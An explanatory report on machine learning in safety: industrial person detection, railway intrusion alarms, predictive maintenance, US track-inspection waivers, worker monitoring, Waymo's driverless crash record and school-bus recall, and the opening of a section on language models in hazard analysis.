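TCAS detects aircraft by their transponders, but fallen rocks, worn bearings and people who climb onto a railway line have none. Railways and factories have to find them with cameras, radar, vibration sensors and other instruments. Some learned components detect a person or object where there should be none, and others use measurements from a machine to detect that it has begun to fail.

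### From a camera image to a stopped machine

In a factory, an overhead camera can monitor a robot arm's danger zone, which is marked on the floor. In each image, a machine learning model draws a box around everything that resembles a person and gives each box a confidence score. Ordinary code discards the boxes that score below a threshold, estimates where each person's feet are from the bottom edge of the remaining boxes, and checks whether those points lie inside the zone. If it finds a person in the zone in several consecutive images, it cuts power to the arm.

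In an invented example, three images take 0.3 seconds, the calculations take 0.1 and the arm takes 0.6 to brake, for a total of one second. Someone walking at 1.6 metres per second covers 1.6 metres in that time, so the zone has to extend at least that far beyond the arm's reach. Waiting for six images instead of three would prevent some false stops but add about half a metre to the zone.

People can get hurt even if the learned component makes no mistakes. If a forklift knocks the camera sideways, the component still detects everyone, but the code places them on the wrong part of the floor.

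A conventional light curtain, a row of beams that stops the machine when anything interrupts them, avoids these problems, but it also stops the machine for pallets. Brno Region, a Czech regional website, describes a camera sensor from the company Invanta that distinguishes people from material. With this sensor, a production line can keep running while a forklift collects goods from it, and stop only if the driver gets off and walks up to the line. But if the sensor mistakes a crouching worker for a sack, the line keeps running, whereas a light curtain would have stopped it.

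### Intruders on railway lines

A train at 300 km/h that slows by 1 metre per second every second needs about 3.5 kilometres to stop. By the time the driver sees someone on the track, it is usually too late to stop, so equipment beside the line has to raise the alarm well before the train arrives.

*Smart Railway Obstruction Detection System using IoT and Computer Vision* (2026) describes a prototype for lines that elephants cross. An infrared motion sensor activates an ultrasonic sensor, and if the second sensor confirms an intrusion, a camera takes a picture. A small computer beside the track classifies the intruder as an animal, a person or an obstruction, and reports a person if the score is at least 0.5. A radio link carries the alert along the track to a receiver on the train, which warns the driver.

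The version with a $55 computer detects 95 percent of intrusions and costs $100 per kilometre of track. The version with a $22 computer detects 70 percent and costs $20 per kilometre. The researchers propose the more accurate version for stretches with many elephants. On a tight budget, however, the $80 needed to upgrade one kilometre could equip four more kilometres with the cheaper version. If intrusions were spread evenly along the track, this would detect about 11 times as many additional intrusions as the upgrade.

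The driver gets a warning only if every step works. If the motion sensor reacted to 90 percent of intruders and the software recognised 95 percent of those, the driver would be warned of about 86 percent. A rock that has come to rest is about as warm as the ground around it, so it might never trigger the camera.

China has a far larger system, which combines video and radar to detect people and objects on high-speed lines. According to Liu Yan, an official at the National Railway Administration, it has 56,000 cameras at tunnel entrances, bridge ends and other important places, and had led to nearly 310,000 valid alarms by April 2026 (安, 2026, *人工智能+铁路应用场景，国家铁路局有新动作*).

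That is about 5.5 valid alarms per camera, over a period Liu did not specify. "Valid" presumably means that staff found something there, so the figure excludes false alarms. If two-thirds of all alarms were false, staff would have handled about 930,000 in all. The figure also excludes intrusions the system missed.

Counting valid alarms does not show how many accidents the system prevented, because a valid alarm might concern a plastic sheet on the track, or a trespasser who would have left long before the next train. To estimate the benefit, the railway would have to compare accident rates on similar lines with and without the system. It could measure missed dangers more directly by placing dummies and objects on closed track at random times, including at night and in fog, and counting how many the system detects.

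### Vehicles near workers, and workers without helmets

In their study of industrial AI, Chambers and colleagues at HSE describe cameras that stop a refuse truck's bin lift when a worker is in the danger zone, and cameras that warn when pedestrians and vehicles get too close to each other. Other systems detect spills or leaks. Driver monitoring, often for signs of fatigue, made up 9.3 percent of the 247 uses in the study, and 78 percent of those driver-monitoring cases were in logistics and transport.

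Construction companies often use cameras to check that workers are wearing protective equipment such as helmets. The software finds a person and then looks for a helmet on their head. Liu says that Chinese railways use AI similarly during track maintenance, to check that workers are wearing helmets and staying within the permitted area. When a train approaches, separate equipment warns them by voice and vibration to leave the track.

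The benefit of checking for helmets depends on whether supervisors use the results to get more people to wear them, including where there are no cameras. One company in the HSE study uses its CCTV to flag missing protective equipment and traffic violations, and reports problems with blind spots, limited bandwidth and duplicate detections. If a worker without a helmet walks past four cameras, the system may record four violations, so installing more cameras could make a site look more dangerous than it is.

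For 23.5 percent of the computer vision uses, buyers answered "don't know" when asked about the type of AI. A site manager who does not realise that a camera uses machine learning has no reason to test it again when workers start wearing winter clothing.

### A certified learned detector

Certified learned detectors are rare. Fraunhofer IKS, a German research institute, writes in a white paper on industrial person detection that technical and legislative challenges prevent the use of AI in safety-critical environments. But Invanta's *Safer industry thanks to AI* (2025) announces that the company's NeuraSafe camera sensor has been certified to SIL 1 under EN 61508, the European version of IEC 61508, and calls it the first of its kind in the world. When the sensor detects a person in a critical zone, it can stop the machine, prevent it from starting or warn the operator. Invanta's customers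 use its sensors around presses, crushers and robotic lines.

SIL 1 would not be enough for the rotating blade, which requires SIL 2. A SIL 1 rating also does not mean that anyone has measured how many people the sensor misses, because those misses are systematic failures, not random hardware faults. A buyer would need to know the detection rate and the clothing, postures and lighting that the certificate covers, but Invanta's announcement gives none of these.

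Other sensors have reached higher safety levels without having to recognise people. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) explains that machine builders often grade safety functions by performance level (PL) instead of SIL, on a scale from a (lowest) to e (highest).

| Sensor | What it reacts to | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Invanta NeuraSafe, camera with a neural network | A person in the zone | SIL 1 |
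| Sonair ADAR, ultrasound | Anything in the zone above a certain size | SIL 2, PL d |
| Pilz PSENvip, camera on a press brake | Anything that interrupts its light | SIL 3, PL e |

The Sonair entry comes from exida's *EC Type-Examination Certificate* (2026), and the Pilz entry comes from a certificate by the testing company TÜV SÜD, which tested the device against the standard for light-beam protection. A camera can therefore reach SIL 3 if its task is simple enough. According to New Equipment Digest's *Sonair's ADAR One Becomes First 3D Sensor Certified for Human-Robot Safety*, Sonair designed its sensor as an independent safety layer beneath a robot's cameras and AI, much like the conventional scanner on the warehouse truck.

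Buyers also have to check which part of a product a rating covers. The German company LUIS Technology advertises a "safe" AI camera for vehicles. It mentions ASIL-B, a grade from the car industry's safety standard, in connection with the camera's communication, but does not claim that grade for the detection of people.

### Faults as unusual measurements

When a healthy pump works harder, its flow, motor current and temperature rise together. An autoencoder can learn this pattern. It is a neural network that compresses the measurements into fewer numbers and then reconstructs the originals from them. Developers train it on data from healthy operation, so it reconstructs healthy combinations accurately and unfamiliar ones badly. The gap between the real and reconstructed measurements, called the reconstruction error, therefore indicates how unusual the pump's condition is.

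A much simpler model shows the arithmetic. Suppose engineers scale the three measurements from 0 to 100 so that they are roughly equal in a healthy pump. The model compresses them into one number, their average, and uses it as the reconstruction of each measurement. The error is the sum of the squared differences between the measurements and their average, and the alarm sounds when the error exceeds 30.

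| Condition | Flow, current, temperature | Average | Error | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy, half load | 50, 52, 48 | 50 | 8 | No |
| Healthy, high load | 90, 91, 89 | 90 | 2 | No |
| Bearing overheating at half load | 50, 56, 74 | 60 | 312 | Yes |
| Valve stuck open, tank overfilling | 80, 81, 79 | 80 | 2 | No |

A temperature of 74 would be normal at high load, so a temperature alarm set at 95 would not detect the bad bearing. The model detects it because the temperature does not match the other two measurements. But the model does not detect the stuck valve, because the three measurements still match each other while the tank overflows. To detect that fault, the engineers would have to add the tank's level to the data.

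If one healthy reading in 1,000 exceeds the threshold and the pump sends a reading every minute, there will be about 1.4 false alarms a day. A site with 100 such pumps would have 144 a day, enough to cause alarm fatigue. A higher threshold would reduce false alarms, but the software would detect real faults later, or not at all.

Distribution shift from a new liquid, a hot summer or a newly installed seal can also cause a large error when the pump is not in danger, so somebody still has to find out what has changed.

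### How long a part will last

Maintenance planners also want to know how long they can wait before a repair. Suppose a fan vibrates at 4 millimetres per second, the plant's limit is 7, and the vibration is rising by 0.25 a week. At that rate, the fan would reach the limit in 12 weeks. But wear often accelerates. If the weekly rise doubled after four weeks, the fan would reach the limit after a total of eight weeks.

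A learned component can predict how many weeks a fan has left if its developers have records of earlier fans that ran until they failed. The developers label each week's measurements with the number of weeks the fan had left, and the model learns which patterns come shortly before a failure. The prediction is more useful if it is a range. If the range is 6 to 14 weeks, a cautious planner schedules the repair within 6.

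Two models with the same average error can carry very different risks, because this common accuracy score treats a prediction that is three weeks too short the same as one that is three weeks too long. If the prediction is too short, the plant discards a part with some life left in it, but if it is too long, the fan may break while people are working beside it.

Fan and Authried argue in *Making safety tech work* that predictive maintenance reduces workers' exposure to dangerous equipment because it finds hidden defects that fixed schedules miss. That is plausible if a plant keeps its existing inspections. But if it uses the predictions to postpone or drop some, a fault the model misses may stay hidden longer than before.

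### Simulated plants and rare failures

Much research on fault detection uses simulated data. A popular test is the Tennessee Eastman process, a 1993 computer model of a chemical plant with 20 programmed disturbances. Some of these hardly change the measurements, and many methods miss them. To test predictions of how long a machine will last, researchers often use NASA's simulated records of jet engines wearing out. Simulated data make it easy to compare methods, because everyone has the same faults and knows exactly when each one began.

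A high score on simulated faults is weak evidence that a model will detect faults in a working plant. Real sensors drift, operators switch to different raw materials, and a maintenance crew may replace a valve without telling whoever runs the software. Often nobody knows exactly when a fault began. Results from real process plants are much scarcer than simulated ones, partly because companies have little reason to publish their faults. The uses that HSE collected include models that set limits on fill levels and monitor for excess pressure, but a description of a use does not show how many faults the model detects.

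A plant could test fault-detection software by running it for a year without acting on its alarms. Engineers would then count the confirmed faults it had detected and its false alarms, and measure how much earlier it had detected the faults than the existing alarms.

Even a year of good results might include no serious failures. Suppose a company has 500 pumps, and each has a major leak of flammable liquid once in 5,000 years on average. The company can expect one such leak every ten years. If each pump needs a new bearing every five years, the company will replace about 1,000 worn bearings in that time. A model trained on these records would learn a lot about bearings but almost nothing about major leaks.

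Good maintenance makes failure data even scarcer, because crews replace most parts before they fail. Developers can train on healthy data alone, as with the autoencoder, but such a model can't distinguish a serious fault from a trivial one. They can also simulate leaks or deliberately damage parts on a test rig, although a bearing with a drilled hole may not vibrate like one that has worn out over five years. Another approach is to look for common minor faults that sometimes come before a disaster, such as small leaks, but this works only for disasters that develop gradually.

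### Track inspection in the United States

Track defects are common, so US railways have much more data on them. The regulator has had to decide how far automated inspection may replace people. Federal rules normally require inspectors to look over busy track twice a week. Railways also use vehicles that measure the track's geometry, such as the distance between the rails and differences in their height. Comparing these measurements with fixed limits does not require machine learning. Machine learning is more useful for analysing camera images of the track, for example to find broken ties (the beams under the rails) or missing fasteners.

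In April 2025, the Association of American Railroads asked to reduce visual inspections from twice a week to twice a month and add monthly geometry measurements. On 5 December, the regulator, the Federal Railroad Administration (2025), granted a smaller reduction for five years. Its main conditions are:

- Inspectors must still look over the track once a week.
- Vehicles must measure the geometry of main tracks and sidings at least monthly.
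- A qualified person must review the data, and staff must check each defect on site.
- Railways must protect trains from each defect within 24 hours of that review, or immediately if it would require a speed reduction of two or more track classes.
- If measurements show more than 2 defects per 100 miles, or more than 0.1 of the more serious kind, twice-weekly inspections must resume.

Equipment that misses defects makes it easier for a railway to stay under the limit of 2. The agency can check for this by running its own measuring vehicles over the same track. Lowering speed limits just before a measurement also reduces the number of defects counted, so the agency forbids railways to do this and then raise the limits again without making repairs.

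The railways say safety improved in tests by BNSF and Norfolk Southern even with two visual inspections a month, according to The Hill's *Railroads will be allowed to reduce inspections and rely more on technology*. Leffler, in *FRA Greenlights Expanded Rail Track Tech Tests*, quotes the railways' association as saying that automated inspection has cut geometry defects by 90 percent in some cases. But many defects do not involve geometry, so derailments would not necessarily fall by as much. Several railways in the earlier test programmes never reduced visual inspections below the legal minimum, so their results can't show that fewer inspections are safe. The regulator found only "potential safety benefits" in the tests.

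BMWED, the track workers' union, says that automated inspection can detect only 26 percent of track defects. It compares the numbers of defects in the data that two railways submitted before they reduced inspections:

| Railway | Found by inspectors | Of these, geometry defects | Found by automated inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| BNSF | 7,142 | 156 | 719 |
| Union Pacific | 645 | 16 | 35 |

The inspectors found more defects in total, but their totals include defects in ties, fasteners and other parts that geometry vehicles do not measure. If the vehicles' defects all concern geometry, as they should, the vehicles found more than four times as many geometry defects as BNSF's inspectors and twice as many as Union Pacific's. The comparison is rough because the union says that some defects appear repeatedly in the data. BNSF's inspectors found at least 42 of the more serious geometry defects,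 while the vehicles found 10.

These figures support using both methods, which is what the unions want. TTD's *Transportation Labor Opposes Rail Industry's Dangerous Push to Weaken Track Inspections* (2025) accepts that the technology detects some geometry defects better than the human eye, but opposes using it to replace visual inspections. A monthly geometry measurement is no substitute for a visual inspection when the defect is a broken fastener. If visual inspections are evenly spaced and the inspector always notices the broken fastener, it goes undetected for an average of 1.75 days with twice-weekly inspections and 3.5 days with weekly ones. Whether the longer delay causes more derailments depends on how quickly such defects become dangerous, which none of these counts measure.

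The waiver should produce better evidence, because railways have to report every derailment on the track it covers and how far they have actually reduced inspections. Altoona Mirror's *Norfolk Southern* (2026) illustrates why the second requirement matters. Four trains derailed near Altoona, Pennsylvania, in 2026, two of them after the waiver took effect there on 2 August. Norfolk Southern says it had not reduced visual inspections in the area. If so, fewer inspections cannot explain the derailments, and a good safety record there would not show that the railway could safely reduce inspections.

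Congress has considered ending the experiment. *Amendment Offered by Ms. Titus of Nevada* would legally require at least two visual inspections a week on main lines of class 3 or higher. A House committee adopted it 35 to 31 in May 2026 (Roll Call, *Surface transportation bill approved by House committee*, 2026). But Davis writes in *Bury the BUILD Act and start over in 2027* (2026) that the full House had not voted on the surface transportation bill containing it and probably would not before the new Congress in January. The regulator plans to decide after the waiver's first year whether to allow even fewer inspections.

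### Injuries prevented

Nobody has a good estimate of how many workplace injuries these systems prevent. The HSE survey asked how AI had improved health and safety, and some companies mentioned fewer accidents. But the researchers recruited respondents mainly through LinkedIn, and anonymous reports of fewer accidents do not establish that AI was the reason.

The study is more useful for showing what companies use AI for. The most common use was writing safety documents, at 25.1 percent, while predictive maintenance made up only 3.6 percent, or about nine uses. These shares are approximate because the researchers sorted the descriptions with software that was right for 84 to 87 percent of a sample, and a third of the uses fell under "Other" in the broader of their two classifications.

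RAND Europe, a research institute, looked for evidence of effects on workers. Its review, Lloyd's Register Foundation's *The impact of emerging technology on safety at work* (2025), drew on 91 studies of six technologies:

| Technology | Quality of evidence |
|---|---|
| Smartphone apps | Moderate to high |
| Augmented and virtual reality | Moderate |
| Software that assigns and monitors work | Low |
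| Wearable devices | Low |
| Robots that work alongside people | Low |
| AI that detects emotions | Low |

The best evidence concerns apps, such as one that warns farm supervisors about heat. Many of these apps need no machine learning. The six technologies in the review did not include camera-based person detection or predictive maintenance. The review also found that new devices could supply rich data for evaluations, but that few people use the data to study worker safety.

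Fan and Authried cite a survey of small and medium-sized British firms in which 26 percent reported better factory safety or security after taking part in digital technology programmes. The figure covers digital technology in general, and some of these firms might have improved only their security.

Serious accidents are too rare for one company to learn much from its own records. If 100 warehouses have a total of 20 truck injuries a year and cameras prevent 30 percent of them, the expected number falls to 14, but two years could easily differ by that much by chance. With five years of data before and after the cameras are installed, the expected totals would be 100 and 70, a much clearer difference. But by then the warehouses would probably have changed their trucks, layouts and staff too. Installing the cameras first in a randomly chosen half of the warehouses would help separate the cameras'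 effect from that of the other changes.

### Workers under observation

A camera that protects workers can also monitor them, and many workers object to that. The RAND Europe review describes concerns that wearable devices invade privacy, add to stress and shift responsibility for safety from employers to workers. Workers whose employers used AI to detect emotions reported hiding their feelings, and saw the technology as a sign that their employers did not trust them. Some women feared that it would reinforce discrimination. But one study in the United States and Finland found workers willing to wear devices for health and safety.

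Supporters reply that software can watch places that safety officers rarely visit, and that employers can limit what they do with the data. At a German call centre in the review, workers and management agreed to use monitoring software only for aggregate results and not to assess individuals. In the HSE study, the company that uses AI to check for protective equipment has supervisors review the findings and does not automate disciplinary action. This protects workers from punishment for a software error, but it may not reassure someone who objects to the supervisor seeing the footage at all.

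Aggregate data are enough to find the aisle with the most near misses. A camera that stops a machine has to react to an individual but does not need to identify them. It can process each image inside the sensor, send only a stop signal and delete the image. Keeping the footage to measure how fast people work does not improve safety, and it gives workers a reason to cover the lens.

Fatigue monitoring is harder to make anonymous because the company knows who is driving. The company could protect the driver's privacy by having the device alert only the driver, not a manager. But a driver who ignored the warnings could then fall asleep at the wheel, endangering people in other cars who have not agreed to take that risk.

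## Automated driving: replacing the driver to reduce crashes

A driverless taxi removes the risk of a driver falling asleep, because software does all the steering, accelerating and braking. Engineers call this Level 4 automation, which means that the car needs no supervision under set conditions, such as in a particular part of a city. Companies offer such cars as a way to reduce crashes, but the software's own errors then become the main hazard. The car therefore has to be acceptably safe in itself as well as safer than the drivers it replaces.

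If automatic emergency braking misses a pedestrian, the driver may still brake, but nobody in a driverless car is ready to take over if its software makes the same mistake. Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, has staff who help its cars remotely, but a car contacts them only when it needs more information about an unusual situation, so it won't contact them about a pedestrian it hasn't detected. Stopping can also be dangerous, because another vehicle may hit a car that stops in a traffic lane.

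An emergency brake might have to act once in ten years, whereas driverless software has to handle every junction, cyclist and badly parked van. Because the software is in constant use, its safety should be judged by how often it crashes per mile, compared with how often people would have crashed over the same miles.

### 271 million miles without a driver

Most of the evidence concerns Waymo because other companies do not publish enough about how far their driverless cars travel. By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. The company compares its crashes, whoever was at fault, with those of human drivers:

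| Crashes per million miles | Human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | Approximate 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 3.77 | 0.67 | 82 percent | 79 to 85 percent |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 1.61 | 0.29 | 82 percent | 77 to 85 percent |
| Serious injury or death | 0.21 | 0.01 | 95 percent | 85 to 99 percent |

The intervals follow from Waymo's totals of about 183, 80 and 3 crashes, treating the human rates as exact.

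Waymo's researchers have published the method in peer-reviewed journals. The largest of these studies, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), covered 56.7 million miles. It found 96 percent fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections than with human drivers, with a confidence interval of 87 to 99 percent. None of the 11 crash types was significantly more common with Waymo.

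Front-to-rear crashes show the smallest improvement in the newest injury data. Waymo's cars had 88, where human drivers would have had about 169. These crashes now make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes, and needless braking would add to them. An independent study of earlier data counted 13 two-vehicle crashes in which a Waymo car was hit from behind and only 2 in which it hit the vehicle ahead. Even so, Waymo's cars were hit from behind 40 percent less often per mile than human-driven ones. The difference could be due to chance, but it gives no sign that needless braking causes many crashes.

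### Building the human baseline

Nobody records every human crash, so Waymo's researchers have to estimate the human rate from police reports and traffic data. Several choices affect the result:

- **Place:** They use crashes from the counties where Waymo operates and give more weight to the areas where its cars drive most, because crash rates are higher in dense parts of a city.
- **Roads and vehicles:** They include only passenger vehicles and leave out freeways.
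- **Type of crash:** They concentrate on injuries and airbags, because Waymo has had to report even scrapes that a person would never report to the police.
- **Unreported crashes:** NHTSA estimates that police never hear of 32 percent of injury crashes, so the researchers raise the human injury rate to allow for them. They make no such correction for airbags or serious injuries.
- **Unit:** They count vehicles in crashes, not crashes.

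The last choice is easy to get wrong. Suppose two people each drive 100 miles and then collide with each other. That is one crash in 200 miles of driving, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles. A driverless car that also crashes once in 100 miles has done as well as each of them, but comparing it with one crash in 200 miles would make it look twice as dangerous.

The correction for unreported crashes has a modest effect on Waymo's reduction. Without the correction, the human injury rate would fall from 3.77 to about 2.56 per million miles, and Waymo's reduction would be 74 percent instead of 82.

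Waymo cannot adjust for time of day, because the human mileage data are annual averages. Crash rates are higher late at night, so the comparison would be unfair to whichever group, Waymo's cars or human drivers, does more of its driving then. The results also cannot be applied to driving in snow, since the cities in the data get very little.

### An independent count

The best check comes from the IIHS preprint *Rise of the machines* (July 2026), in which Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger examined crashes from 2021 to 2024 that operators of driverless cars had reported to NHTSA. They removed duplicates and incidents that did not belong, such as a car scraping its underside on the way into a car park. They then read the descriptions of the remaining 736 crashes and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. They concluded that only 22 percent would have been reported,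 even with the doubtful cases included.

Waymo's cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, 68 percent fewer per mile than human drivers (confidence interval 60 to 75 percent). Crashes with injuries were 81 percent less common (68 to 89 percent). The comparison does not correct for crashes that people fail to report, which probably makes the result conservative.

The study is not completely independent, because its mileage data come from Waymo and its crash descriptions from the operators. Two of its authors had also worked with Waymo researchers on a checklist for such comparisons. But the study used a different method and reached a similar result, so Waymo's calculations are unlikely to have created the benefit.

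The size of the benefit is less certain, especially in San Francisco, where IIHS found 35 percent fewer crashes and Waymo reports 90 percent fewer injury crashes. Part of the gap comes from counting different crashes, but the baselines also differ greatly. Waymo estimates that human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, after weighting the rate towards the streets its cars use and adding unreported crashes. IIHS used the whole urban area, including Oakland, and arrived at 1.27. Against that lower figure, Waymo's current rate of 0.67 would be a reduction of only 47 percent. The true reduction is probably larger than that, since Waymo concentrates on busy streets, but the 90 percent figure is not precise.

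Waymo's record does not apply to other companies either. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) compared early driverless operations in San Francisco with human ride-hail driving. Waymo's cars crashed less often per mile than the human drivers, but cars from Cruise, owned by General Motors, crashed more often. In 2023, a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path, and the company ended driverless operation that October.

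### Empty cars and extra miles

Critics point out that an empty car has no occupants to injure. Hubbard (2026) reports in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* that Waymo's cars carry no passenger for nearly half of their miles in California. Teoh and colleagues agree that driving without passengers lowers the injury rate. Of the 64 Waymo crashes they counted, 31 involved an empty car, and 81 percent of those caused only property damage, compared with 55 percent of the crashes involving occupied cars.

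Waymo replies that it counts injuries to anyone in the crash, including pedestrians and people in other vehicles, and that airbags deploy whether or not a car is occupied. Crashes in which an airbag deployed fell by 82 percent, the same as crashes that caused an injury, so empty seats cannot explain most of the improvement.

Empty miles also reduce the safety benefit of each trip. Suppose a passenger would otherwise have driven their own car, and Waymo drives one empty mile for every mile with the passenger. Waymo has 82 percent fewer injury crashes per mile but drives twice as many miles, so such trips would lead to 64 percent fewer injury crashes. That is still a large benefit, but smaller than the advertised 82 percent.

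Waymo's cars could cover more than five miles for every mile of human driving they replaced before injury crashes increased. But if a passenger would otherwise have taken a train, the trip replaces no human driving and adds risk from the first mile. Waymo gets this arithmetic wrong when it argues that it would have to increase total traffic by over 80 percent before crashes rose overall.

### Too few miles to measure deaths

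Waymo does not compare deaths separately because it has not driven far enough for a statistically meaningful result. In the IIHS study, human drivers were involved in about 22 fatal crashes per billion miles. At that rate, they would average 1.1 fatal crashes over the 50 million miles Waymo drove up to the end of 2024. Waymo had none, but human drivers with the same crash rate would also have none about one time in three.

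At the same human rate, drivers would have about six fatal crashes over 271 million miles. Waymo had three crashes involving serious injury or death, so at most three were fatal. Three would be half the expected number, but a driver with the human rate would have three or fewer about 15 percent of the time by chance. Deaths have probably fallen, given the large drop in serious injuries, but that drop is not a direct measurement of deaths.

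Waymo has also reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in a simulator and replaced one of the drivers with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had initiated the crash, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver. The test includes only crashes that human drivers had, so it cannot measure deaths from crashes that only the software would cause.

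### Driving past school buses

In the United States, drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights because children may be crossing. In October 2025, NHTSA began investigating Waymo after a video from Atlanta showed one of its cars going around a stopped bus, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). St-Pierre (2026) reports in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo* that schools in Austin recorded 19 violations and schools in Atlanta recorded six.

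A software defect could make a Waymo car pass a school bus after first slowing down or stopping for it, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Waymo updated the software on all affected cars by 17 November 2025 and filed a recall in December. In November 2026, NHTSA opened a review of whether the recall had worked, because most of the incidents it knew of had happened after the update. Waymo says it has received no school-bus citations since March.

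Waymo's mileage has grown so quickly that most incidents could fall after the update even if they became rarer per mile, so the timing alone does not prove that the update failed. But an update that had removed the cause should have left very few incidents.

None of this appears in the crash rates. The Machine Record notes in *NHTSA opened a recall query into whether Waymo's software fix stopped its robotaxis* that Waymo's recall filing reported no collisions. To use invented numbers, if the fleet illegally passed one bus a day and one pass in 10,000 hit a child, it would take about 27 years on average for the first child to be hit. Until then, a regulator who looked only at injuries would find nothing to correct.

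Averages over time can also hide a bad software release. Waymo drives more than 4 million miles a week and, at its average rate, has about 2.7 injury crashes in that distance. If a faulty release doubled that rate for two weeks, it would add about five crashes to a total of 183, and the overall reduction would still round to 82 percent.

Crash rates are also hard to estimate for small groups of road users, such as cyclists. IIHS found that automated cars had 19 percent more crashes with cyclists per mile than human drivers. But this was based on only three crashes, and the interval ran from 62 percent fewer to 269 percent more, so IIHS could not rule out that the cars were more dangerous to cyclists. Waymo's data from two years later include 9 injury crashes with cyclists where human drivers would have had 65, which is much better evidence that its cars are not more dangerous to them.

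### Three standards for "safe enough"

Suppose that 100 people a year die in a city's traffic when people drive, and that only 50 would die if software drove every car. The software prevents 58 of the original deaths but causes 8 that a person would have avoided. The effect differs between groups:

| Deaths a year | People drive | Software drives |
|---|---|---|
| People in cars | 60 | 18 |
| Pedestrians | 30 | 20 |
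| Cyclists | 10 | 12 |
| Total | 100 | 50 |

The software easily meets the standard of **fewer crashes than people overall**. The main argument for this standard is that every year of delay leads to 50 more deaths in this city. Waymo cites a study by the research institute RAND, which found that releasing driverless cars slightly better than people could prevent more harm than waiting years for much better ones. In *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often than human drivers*, the Governors Highway Safety Association, which represents US state road safety offices, similarly objects that people have expected driverless cars to be flawless while accepting human drivers' crash record.

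But this standard gives the developer no reason to prevent the 8 new deaths, since the software would pass even if it caused 40 more. The standard is also low. As Teoh and colleagues point out, the human average includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers, so a car can beat it without being safe.

The software fails the standard of being **no worse for any group of road users**, because two more cyclists die each year. Cyclists get no benefit from the software and did not choose to share the road with it, so they have a reasonable complaint. Yet a regulator who banned the software on these grounds would let 50 more people die to protect two. It would make more sense to keep the cars off streets with many cyclists, or make them drive more slowly there, until the developer fixes the problem.

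This standard is also hard to test. A result of "not significantly worse" may mean only that there were too few crashes to tell, as with the three cyclists in the IIHS study. If a regulator checks 20 groups for which the software is exactly as safe as human drivers, there is about a 40 percent chance that at least one will look significantly worse by luck.

Whether the software is as good as a careful and competent driver depends on how the regulator applies that standard. If the regulator applies it to every crash, the software fails 8 times a year, but no human driver could be sure of passing, because careful people make mistakes too. If the regulator applies it to total deaths, it has to know how many people would die if everyone drove carefully. The software would pass if that number were 60 and fail if it were 40.

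Nobody can yet calculate the crash rate of sober, attentive drivers from crash records, because nobody knows how many miles they drive. Waymo instead models an unimpaired driver whose eyes are on the danger, and compares how well the model and its software avoid particular collisions. It has also worked with the insurer Swiss Re to compare its cars with newer human-driven ones, which tend to have better safety equipment. Over 25 million miles, Waymo had 90 percent fewer injury claims than the newer cars, and 92 percent fewer than all human-driven cars. The comparison with newer cars controls for the vehicle, but not for whether the driver was sober and attentive.

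The school-bus failures show why it matters whether automated cars are compared with people in general or with a careful driver. Waymo still had fewer crashes than people, and the recall filing reported no injuries to children that would have made its safety record for them worse, but a careful driver stops for a school bus. A regulator can let a fleet keep operating because it prevents injuries overall and still require the company to correct errors that a careful driver would not make. If the errors continue after the correction, as NHTSA suspects here, the regulator can restrict the cars around school buses and let them keep driving elsewhere.

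## AI in safety analysis: hazard studies, incident records and proofs

Waymo's school-bus violations came to light through videos and school records, without a reported collision. Safety analysts try to find such dangers before they hurt anyone. AI can help them list what could go wrong with a design, search records of near misses, and prove that software meets its specification. AI used this way doesn't control the equipment, so it affects safety only by influencing what engineers build, change or leave alone.

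### Two ways to look for hazards

A hazard and operability study (HAZOP) is a systematic examination of a process for problems that could endanger people or equipment or hinder operation, as *From nuclear safety to LLM security* (2025) defines it. A team of engineers and operators goes through the plant's drawings in four steps:

1. They divide the plant into small sections, such as a single pipe.
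2. They take a property of that section, such as flow, and combine it with guide words such as "no", "more", "less" and "reverse".
3. For each combination, they write down possible causes, the consequences and the existing protection.
4. Where the protection is too weak, they recommend a change.

In a pipe that brings cooling water to a chemical reactor, "no flow" might result from a stopped pump or a closed valve. The reactor would overheat, and the only protection might be a temperature alarm, so the team might recommend an automatic shutdown when the flow drops. Applying five guide words to four properties in each of a plant's 100 sections produces 2,000 questions. At three minutes each, they would take the whole team 100 hours.

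Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA) starts from control instead of pipes. It grew out of an accident model by the safety engineer Nancy Leveson. In complex systems with a lot of software, *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) explains, most accidents begin with unsafe interactions between components that are all working as designed. STPA also has four steps:

1. The analysts name the losses they want to prevent, such as a death, and the hazards that could lead to them, such as an overheated reactor.
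2. They draw a diagram of who or what controls what, and what feedback each controller gets.
3. They check when each command would be dangerous.
4. They look for scenarios that could lead to a dangerous command, and write constraints to prevent them.

For the third step, *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (Hong, Timperley and Kästner, 2025) uses a checklist to consider whether a command could be absent, incorrect, badly timed, out of sequence, too long or cut short.

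Suppose the reactor's software opens the catalyst valve and then the cooling valve. It also freezes every valve when any alarm sounds, so that an operator can investigate. If an unrelated alarm sounds between the two commands, catalyst flows in without cooling, although nothing has broken. An analyst using the checklist would find this case by asking what happens when the cooling command is absent. The constraint is that catalyst must never flow unless cooling water does. A HAZOP team would also consider "no flow" in the cooling pipe, but might think only of pumps and blocked valves as causes.

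### Language models as analysts

Both methods break a large problem into many small questions, which a language model can answer in minutes. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* says that cost, not doubt about its value, limits the use of STPA.

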